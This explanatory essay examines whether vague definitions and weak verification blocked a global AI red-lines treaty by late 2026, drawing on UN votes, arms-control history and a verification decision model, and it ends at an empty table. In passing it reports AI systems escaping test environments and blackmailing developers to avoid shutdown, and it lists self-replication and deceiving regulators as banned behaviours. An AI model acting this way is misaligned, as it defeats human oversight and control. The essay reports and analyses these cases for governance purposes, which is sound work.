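# Did Undefined Terms and Missing Verification Block an International AI Treaty?

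## The call for AI red lines and the treaty that was not agreed

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specific use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that allows no exceptions. In September 2025 a coalition of scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. By late November 2026 no binding global agreement existed, and governments had not begun to negotiate one. A common explanation is that nobody could define what the agreement would ban or check whether other countries were obeying it. If that is right, better definitions and monitoring should bring a treaty closer, but if governments had other reasons, solving both problems might not produce one.

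### What the campaign asked for

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the campaign, which they launched on 22 September 2025 as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. It then had more than 200 individual signatories and 50 organisations, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 people and 90 organisations.

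The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland; and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the agency that inspects for chemical weapons. Some of the signatories work for companies that an agreement would restrict, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Several serving legislators signed as individuals, but no national government signed.

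The text is short, and its central request is for an agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaigners therefore knew from the start that definition and verification would be the hard parts, and they included both in the request.

In the questions and answers published with the call, the organisers describe two acceptable outcomes for the end of 2026. Either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or ministers from a group of willing states would jointly launch negotiations on a treaty. The organisers never planned for a signed treaty by December 2026, so the fair test of the deadline is whether governments had started to negotiate.

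The organisers argue that any treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee it. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violations. The organisers' model for international verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

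The idea of red lines was older than the campaign. In March 2024 Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. The hosts, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records, were the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI. The outcome was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five limits. No AI system should:

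- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The limit on deception protects the tests that the other limits depend on, since a regulator learns little from testing a system that can hide its capabilities. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof that their systems would stay within the limits.

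### Red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours

All five of the IDAIS limits concern what an AI system does or can do. The organisers of the Global Call kept replication, weapons and cyberattacks, did not list power-seeking or deception as separate items, and added a group of prohibitions on what people do with AI. Their examples, as they stood in mid-2026, were these:

| Example | Kind | What an agreement would prohibit |
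|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Handing launch authority or other critical command decisions to AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct |
| Human impersonation | Use | Systems that let users believe they are dealing with a person |
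| Children's safety | Use | AI-made child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Systems that out-persuade human experts, when someone uses them to manipulate large populations |
| Malicious cyber use | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of hacking agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons |
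| Autonomous self-replication | Behaviour | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control of them |

Red lines can restrict how people use an AI system or how the system itself behaves. *AI governance through global red lines* illustrates both kinds with surveillance. Under a use red line, an operator may own a system that could track people in public, but must not deploy it for that purpose. Under a behaviour red line, the developer must build the system so that it will not track a user's neighbours, even if the user orders it to or tries to trick it.

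People carry the legal duty in both cases, because a treaty cannot bind software, but the evidence that would reveal a violation differs. An inspector checking whether a country had broken the nuclear rule would study how its armed forces take launch decisions. Checking whether a developer had broken the self-replication rule would require testing the model, including with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round its safeguards. A difficulty that is severe for one kind of red line may hardly arise for the other, so a single verdict on whether "AI red lines" can be defined or verified is likely to be wrong about half the list.

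The organisers do not endorse any of these examples as final text, and they leave the exact wording to later talks between scientists and diplomats. How precise each item could become needs close examination. By the campaign's own account, participants at six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of risk, from loss of control to children's safety. But people can agree that an area is dangerous long before they agree on the wording of a ban.

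### Declarations, treaties and what the clauses do

A declaration records what its signatories intend. A government that ignores one may damage its reputation, but it breaks no legal obligation. A binding agreement, such as a treaty or a protocol to a treaty, creates legal obligations that the participating states can hold each other to.

There are many declarations on AI. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that calls for a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, but it means that nearly every government has endorsed one of the red lines in the table. The organisers also cite a 2024 understanding, likewise not a treaty, in which the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

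President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Its signatories commit to "a structured framework for cooperation", with common methods for evaluating frontier (the most capable) models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ten companies and six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

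The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding regional treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in September 2024. A framework convention sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed obligations for later. This one requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is neither global nor a list of red lines, but it rules out the simplest version of the technical explanation, that AI is too hard to define for any treaty.

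The definitions in a treaty determine which acts or objects it bans. Under the rule against self-replication, for example, one government might count any software agent that copies its own files to a backup server, while another might count only a model that spreads across the internet against its owner's wishes. Unless the treaty defines self-replication, engineers do not know what to avoid, and a government accused of cheating can reply that the treaty never covered the act.

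A verification provision sets out how the parties check on each other: who may inspect what, how often, and what happens if they find a violation. It may require governments to declare their facilities, admit inspectors or accept outside audits. It also depends on the definition, because inspectors need to know what counts as a breach before they can look for one.

### Where matters stood at the end of 2026

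Government interest was high. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN had also built some of the institutions campaigners were counting on, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum that they hoped would define red lines at its July meeting in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists four measures that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced there, none of which is a set of prohibitions: a child safety pledge, a fund, a network for building expertise and an initiative on environmental transparency.

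In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on red lines and to establish independent verification of AI safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported. More than 27 heads of state and government signed a statement that AI should remain under human control. The campaign's organisers, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, welcomed it in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They recalled the deadline and narrowed their first demand to a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI. A year after the campaign's launch, they were still urging governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them.

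On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted it ready within a year, which was already past the campaign's deadline. The summit's closing "Call to Action" urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that negotiations urgently needed to start on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons, the red line with the longest diplomatic history, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

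### The technical explanation and its two claims

In its strongest form, the technical explanation holds that even governments that sincerely wanted red lines could not have committed to them. A government will accept a binding ban only if it knows what it is giving up and can see that its rivals are giving up the same, and with AI it could know neither. No clear line separates self-improvement from ordinary software development, or mass manipulation from ordinary advertising, so a cautious country might halt useful work while a less scrupulous one carried on under a narrower reading of the ban. The cautious country might never find out, because nobody can tell what a model can do by looking at the building that houses it.

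The argument combines two independent claims about why states could not commit. The definition claim is that the prohibited uses and behaviours were too poorly defined to write down, and the verification claim is that nobody could check compliance. Each claim has a factual part, that the problem is hard, and a causal part, that it stopped governments from committing.

Some of the frankest support for the factual parts of the claim comes from people who want red lines. *AI governance through global red lines* treats definition and compliance as separate challenges, and gives power-seeking as an example of something hard to define. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer counts as an undue increase in an AI system's influence, or whether a request for more computing power does when the user's goal is harmless. The article still offers a candidate wording, an action that leaves the system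 with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", and describes self-replication as easier to define because it consists of identifiable acts. It proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area case by case. The campaign's organisers expect the negotiations themselves to produce the definitions. If they are right, the definitions may have been missing in 2026 because the negotiations had not taken place, which would mean the definition claim reverses cause and effect.

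The same article is much more pessimistic about compliance. It argues that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to give high-confidence guarantees, and a fuller analysis would probably show that they do cross the line, since they learn by imitating people, who do not always behave safely. Ordinary testing does not prove compliance either, because attackers search for the rare prompt that defeats a safeguard.

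This problem is between a developer and its regulator, though, while the verification claim concerns a problem between states. A government might trust its tests of its own companies' models and still have no access to a rival's. Even with inspectors in every foreign data centre, it might not know what the models there would do. Red lines on AI behaviour face both problems, while a ban on giving AI control of nuclear launches mostly faces the one between states.

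These advocates all accept that the problems are real, but they reject the argument that states therefore could not commit, and none concludes that governments should wait. The OECD article compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators set the required level of safety before operators know how to reach it, and proposes the same rule for AI developers. The IDAIS scientists said in 2024 that keeping AI within their red lines "is possible" with a concerted effort on both governance and technical methods. Türk and Guterres describe verification as something governments should build together.

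A competing explanation is political rather than technical. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, described international regulation as little more than a "pipe dream" because the United States and China each want the upper hand in AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He was objecting to international control itself, and a sharper definition or a better inspection method would not obviously answer that objection.

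## How unclear terms or missing checks could stop a treaty, and how to tell a cause from an excuse

A government that would sign a treaty if it could check on its rivals may give the same public reason for refusing as a government that does not want the treaty at all. Telling them apart requires knowing how vague wording or weak checks would stop a willing government, and what that government would do differently from an unwilling one.

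### How unclear terms can stop a treaty

Unclear terms can stop a treaty at the drafting stage. Each government wants wording that covers its rival's projects and spares its own, and without an accepted technical meaning for a term such as "self-improvement", negotiators may never agree on a text. But one participant in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. For example, a ban on AI systems that rewrite their own code would be easy to state, but a model could comply with it while designing a more capable successor.

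Once a treaty is in force, a rival can exploit its gaps. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the ban technically allowed. A government that foresees such loopholes may refuse to sign.

A government may also fear accusations it cannot answer. The interviews give the example of compiler optimisation, a routine step in which software automatically makes a program run faster. A rival could call this a violation of a loosely worded ban on self-improvement, and the accused government would have no clear text to cite in its defence.

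But vagueness does not always prevent agreement. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that states often prefer less precise commitments. Lamberth and Scharre write that early limits on submarines and aircraft failed because of how armed forces used them in war, not because states could not define a submarine. Two governments may also argue over a clause's wording when both understand what it would ban and their actual disagreement is that one of them does not want the ban.

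### How missing checks can stop a treaty

Without checks, each side fears that it alone will comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this fear for a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. In its illustrative numbers, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore race, even though both would prefer a joint pause.

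Checks help only if they catch cheating in time. Gan assumes a follower that starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, that time falls to less than nine months a year into the pause and less than six months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

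According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it at the weakest check, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Near-perfect inspection of known data centres adds little if a rival could train the same model in a hidden one.

### A simple decision rule

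A rule of thumb can bring these considerations together. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A state signs if:

B − V − (1 − d)qL − S > 0

- B is the gain from mutual restraint, such as a lower risk of catastrophe.
- V is the advantage the state gives up by restraining itself.
- d is the chance of detecting cheating in time to respond.
- q is the chance that the rival cheats.
- L is the loss if the rival cheats undetected.
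- S is the cost of being inspected, including any secrets that inspectors learn.

The term (1 − d)qL is the expected loss from undetected cheating. In every row below, B is 10 and q is 0.5.

| Situation | V | d | L | S | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | −3 | Refuses |
| Good checks | 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 1 | +3 | Signs |
| Restraint costs too much, even with perfect checks | 12 | 1.0 | 20 | 1 | −3 | Refuses |
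| Weak checks, but cheating does little harm | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | +4.2 | Signs |
| Good checks, but inspection costs too much | 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | −1 | Refuses |

The first two rows differ only in the quality of the checks, so weak verification is the true cause of that refusal. The state would sign once the chance of detection rose above one half. When V is 12, no value of d would make the state sign, because it gives up more than it could gain from mutual restraint. If it blames verification anyway, it is using a pretext, which is a stated reason whose removal would not change the decision. Both states end up at −3, and an outsider who sees only the refusal cannot tell which state is using a pretext.

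When the state would lose only 2 from undetected cheating, it signs despite weak checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise judges the stability of AI agreements partly by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. In the last row, less intrusive inspection would change the decision. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this conflict between transparency and security the main obstacle to arms control, and think it explains why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had no weapons to hide.

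Unclear terms have no separate variable because they act through the others. Loopholes raise q, disputes over what counts as a breach lower d, and vague wording makes V uncertain. Suppose checks are good, but the state thinks a broad reading of the ban (V = 12) is as likely as a narrow one (V = 4). Its expected V is 8, the result is −1, and the state refuses the treaty. A definition that fixed the narrow reading would raise the result to +3, so the missing definition is the true cause of the refusal.

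Technical research on verification mostly tries to raise d and lower S. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly assumes "substantial political will", in effect that B is well above V. This assumption is reasonable for studying inspection methods, but research that relies on it cannot show that better methods would have produced a treaty. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

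The rule treats q as fixed, although good checks also discourage cheating. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make secret advance no more attractive than compliance, because a country that is caught ends up back in the race. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a cautious government might demand a much higher chance of detection.

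The rule also ignores false alarms. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe an American nuclear test in Alaska in 1965 with a yield of 80 kilotons. A formula based on tests in Nevada, where the rock carries seismic waves differently, gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Errors like that would lead inspectors to accuse states that had complied.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

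An obstacle is a necessary cause of a refusal if the state would have signed without it. It is a sufficient cause if it would have stopped the treaty even with everything else in order. In the first row of the table, weak checks are both necessary and sufficient. A contributing cause pushes a state towards refusal but is not enough by itself. For example, starting from the row with good checks, the result stays at +1 if only d is lowered to 0.6 or only S is raised to 3. Making both changes brings it to −1, and the state refuses, but fixing either problem would be enough to make it sign.

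Suppose V is 12 and d is 0.2, which gives −11. Better checks that raise d to 0.8 would still leave the result at −5, and reducing V to 4 instead would leave it at −3. Either obstacle is enough to block the treaty, so removing only one would not unblock it. A government in this position that cites verification is describing a real problem, but it is also making an excuse, because solving that problem would not change its decision. If its interests later changed, the verification problem would remain.

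Daley cites an example from the debate over banning all nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The effect was real, but its usefulness for cheating depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and treat any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, where some demands that look like engineering requirements would serve mainly to block the agreement.

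### Five tests of a stated reason

Outsiders cannot observe V directly, but they can look for behaviour that would differ between a willing government and an unwilling one:

1. Removal: does the refusal persist once the obstacle is gone?
2. Precedent: have the same states accepted equally vague terms or weak checks before?
3. Partial agreement: do they accept the part that negotiators can define and inspectors can check?
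4. Effort: do they spend money and political capital on removing the obstacle?
5. Consistency: do their reasons change when somebody answers one of them?

The removal test comes closest to the definition of a pretext, but obstacles seldom disappear completely. By 1990 American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on new ways to verify two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Bush administration then said it needed an implementation period of unstated length before it could consider further limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that unwillingness had been the main obstacle all along. The evidence is strong but not decisive, because the new procedures measured large explosions, while a complete ban would also have required detecting small ones.

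A refusal can also outlast its original cause because each government expects the other to keep racing. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is good enough to support a pause, so two governments may keep racing even if both would prefer the agreement.

Governments joined the Biological Weapons Convention without an inspection system, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with the SALT missile treaties. A state that signed those agreements cannot claim that it only accepts treaties with foreign inspectors, but it can fairly argue that undetected cheating on an AI treaty would harm it more than cheating on the earlier ones. Political conditions also differ. In a 2026 book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman links the choice between light and intensive monitoring to uncertainty created by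 events such as leadership changes and social unrest.

If a state accepts a partial agreement, that suggests the obstacle it cited really did block the rest. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspection. But a state may also accept a partial limit because it gives up little by doing so. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose the 150-kiloton threshold mainly because it would have little effect on American weapons programmes. A state may also reject a partial limit because it wants a broader one. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the two 150-kiloton treaties from the Senate because he was seeking a complete ban, and supporters of that ban feared that its opponents would attach crippling conditions to ratification.

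A state's effort to improve checks helps show whether their absence is its real reason for refusing, because the effort takes money and work. In the table, better checks take a willing state from refusal to an agreement worth 3, so it has a reason to help fund them. The state for which V is 12 gains nothing from them. However, states can also use research to delay a treaty, and honest research can look like a delaying tactic. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive test ban. A small state may also do nothing because it has no laboratories or expects larger states to do the work.

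Demanding inspections is weaker evidence of effort than spending on them. In *The politics of verification*, a 1985 analysis from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator at the first SALT talks. President Richard Nixon told Smith's team to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept.

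The consistency test gives a mixed result for President Ronald Reagan, who decided in July 1982 not to resume talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. In *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats On Test Ban*, the columnist Jack Anderson reported from secret documents that Reagan made this decision because American experts lacked adequate means to detect Soviet violations. If officials gave that reason in private too, it was more than a public excuse. In December 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to admit inspectors if the United States joined a halt in testing. Reagan then reconsidered his flat refusal to talk and proposed a meeting of experts, according to Time.

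But that same month, the White House said that testing would remain necessary as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The statement, held by the Reagan Library, lists better verification as only one of several conditions for a complete ban, alongside deep arms cuts and a better balance of conventional forces. A Reagan Library document from March 1986 repeats those conditions. The administration had also raised its standard for checking treaties from "adequate" to "effective", as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* records.

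A government can have several honest reasons for refusing from the start, so a list of conditions doesn't prove bad faith. A new reason or a higher standard is more suspicious when it appears only after someone has met the old one. In Reagan's case, verification was probably a real obstacle, but he would probably have refused even if inspections had solved that problem, because they could not have removed the stated need to keep testing.

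## The reasons governments gave for declining binding limits, 2023–2026

Between October 2023 and November 2026, no government had to vote on a binding global treaty on AI red lines, because negotiations on one never opened. Governments turned down weaker measures in those years: national laws, summit declarations and non-binding General Assembly resolutions. Their explanations still show which objections they chose to make in public, and when.

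### Britain and the Paris summit

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, gave an early version of the technical explanation on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", both because it would always presume in favour of innovation and because it was hard to write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

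Sunak called support for innovation "a point of principle" and gave the lack of understanding of AI as a second argument. If he meant this literally, better knowledge of AI would have answered only the second argument. He was talking about British legislation, but he reasoned similarly about diplomacy, saying that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to tackle them together without one.

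Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise in comments the University of Oxford (2023) published the same day. He called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how it works and what it does. His objection is strongest for red lines on how AI is used, since a legislator can forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons without knowing why a neural network produces a given output.

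Sunak lost office in July 2024, so there is no way to know whether he would have legislated once he understood more. In February 2025 the new British government declined to sign the Paris AI summit's joint statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity about global governance. This argument resembles Sunak's, but he thought it was too early for firm rules, while the new government wanted a more concrete text.

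The United States did not sign in Paris either. Vice President J.D. Vance used his speech there to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as Michael Kratsios, President Trump's director of science and technology policy, later put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vance objected to the subject of the meeting, so clearer drafting would not have resolved his objection.

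### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In autumn 2025 governments voted on something close to a single red line, Mexico's proposed General Assembly resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the Assembly demanded in the resolution that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Mexico's delegate told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the draft created no new process and cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

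The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

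Russia gave the most explicit definitional objection on record. Its delegate called Mexico's initiative "clearly premature" because countries had no shared understanding of key concepts, including artificial intelligence and human control. Without agreed language, he argued, any commitment would be speculative and open to many readings. He also said that such discussions touched extremely sensitive matters and belonged mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. An agreed definition of AI would not have met this second objection, because Mexico's text would still have come from the General Assembly.

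Other nuclear powers had already affirmed that humans should stay in control, even though the term was undefined. Australia's delegate welcomed the resolution's support for existing commitments by China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the adopted text, takes note of the affirmation of human control that the United States and China made in November 2024, and of a similar one by France and Britain. These are political statements, and a state can accept vague terms more easily in a promise it wrote itself than in a demand drafted by others.

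Three of the four nevertheless voted against the resolution. France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025), also delivered on behalf of Britain and the United States, criticizes the resolution only for not sufficiently reflecting the potential benefits of AI. It then repeats the three governments' commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

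The three governments promise control over critical actions, while the Assembly demanded control over whole systems, which could include communications equipment far from any launch decision. This difference might have been a problem for them, and a redraft could have addressed it. But they did not raise it, and their complaint about missing benefits concerned neither definitions nor compliance.

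Switzerland voted in favour despite conceptual doubts. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that the text overlooked what is specific about human control in the nuclear field, and that one paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses particular to AI. Switzerland abstained on that paragraph and supported the rest. Any government that objected only to the wording could have done the same. However, Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so loose language about controlling them could affect it very little.

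Japan abstained, citing the need to balance AI's risks and opportunities. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". If he was right, softer wording had already failed once to change their votes.

China and India did not mention this resolution in their spoken explanations before the vote, though both discussed other nuclear resolutions. When discussing a Japanese draft, China objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and argued that such measures should be voluntary and fit each country's circumstances. Its objection concerned nuclear arsenals, but a government with that view would probably also resist intrusive checks on military AI.

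Analysts have mostly explained the result politically. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

### The American objection to global governance

At the UN in September 2025, Kratsios rejected all global governance of AI. Weeks later the United States applied that position by voting against a modest resolution, the second from the First Committee, on AI in the military domain generally. It encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and challenges and set up three days of informal talks in 2026. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voting no.

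The American delegation said the text risked starting down a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology". In its *Explanation of vote After the vote*, the delegation called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation. It added that the American military already had its own policy on autonomy in weapons and its own ethical principles for AI. The delegation did not mention unclear terms or checking compliance.

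Klare notes that a year earlier, under President Joe Biden, the United States had voted for a similar resolution. In those twelve months, the administration and its view of the UN changed, but military AI did not become much harder to define or inspect. This is about as close as the record comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that technical difficulty did not decide the American vote. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, since both resolutions only asked governments to keep talking.

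Kratsios repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules should be local because bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption. He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He spoke before the leaders issued their joint statement (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

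The United States then signed that statement, the non-binding Delhi Declaration, alongside China, the other G7 countries and the EU, according to Brookings, an American think tank. So the administration could accept a joint text on AI if it imposed no obligations. Kratsios had also warned against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Those two criticisms cover most possible agreements, because a declaration without obligations is easy to call symbolic and any treaty limits what a state may decide for itself.

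Earlier the same month, neither the United States nor China had signed the declaration of a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. In September, Trump himself attacked a "globalist scheme" in the General Assembly. By then American officials had been making the same argument to very different audiences for a year. This counts in their favour under the consistency test, but the reason they kept giving was political.

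### Russia's draft and the American–Chinese talks

In November 2026, this time Russia proposed a resolution on AI governance, and Western governments opposed it in the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

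The objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus, and the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because no money was secured for the poorest countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue on AI.

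Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft had won over countries that wanted a digital future free of dictates from certain states and corporations (Kommersant, *Зампостпреда при ООН*, 2026). The newspaper also noted that the draft left out military uses.

That exclusion matters for judging Russia's position in 2025, when it opposed a commitment on nuclear command partly because countries had no agreed definition of AI. In 2026 it asked countries to vote on a text about AI governance that called for protecting human rights throughout the life of AI systems. Russia could fairly reply that a text on cooperation needs less precision than a demand about nuclear weapons. But both positions also fit a simpler pattern, in which Russia supports UN work on AI that does not affect its armed forces.

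After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Without a written agreement, neither government has to define "involved", and neither has a text to hold the other to. It is not known why they left the agreement unwritten.

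### Officials who asked for limits

Many governments wanted to go further. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Speaking about AI does not amount to requesting a treaty, but 118 states had already voted for human control of nuclear command. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

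"The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He directed his call for red lines at the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). An agreement among those countries could achieve a lot without the rest of the world, but it would need the United States, whose government had rejected the idea most firmly.

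Türk also gave two examples of "too powerful" AI: systems that escape their testing environment and systems that blackmail developers to avoid being switched off. Engineers can recognise both behaviours in a test. Stanciuc points out that the first had already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Türk's examples are not yet precise enough for a treaty, since a ban would have to distinguish a real escape from a harmless error in a badly secured test. Arete News reported that Türk also planned to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks already within their control.

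### How often each reason occurs

The table sorts the reasons given in 14 public statements from October 2023 to November 2026. In each statement, one or more governments speaking together explained why they declined to legislate, sign, support a resolution or accept international control. A statement can contain several reasons, so the numbers add up to more than 14.

| Kind of reason | Statements | Who and when |
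|---|---|---|
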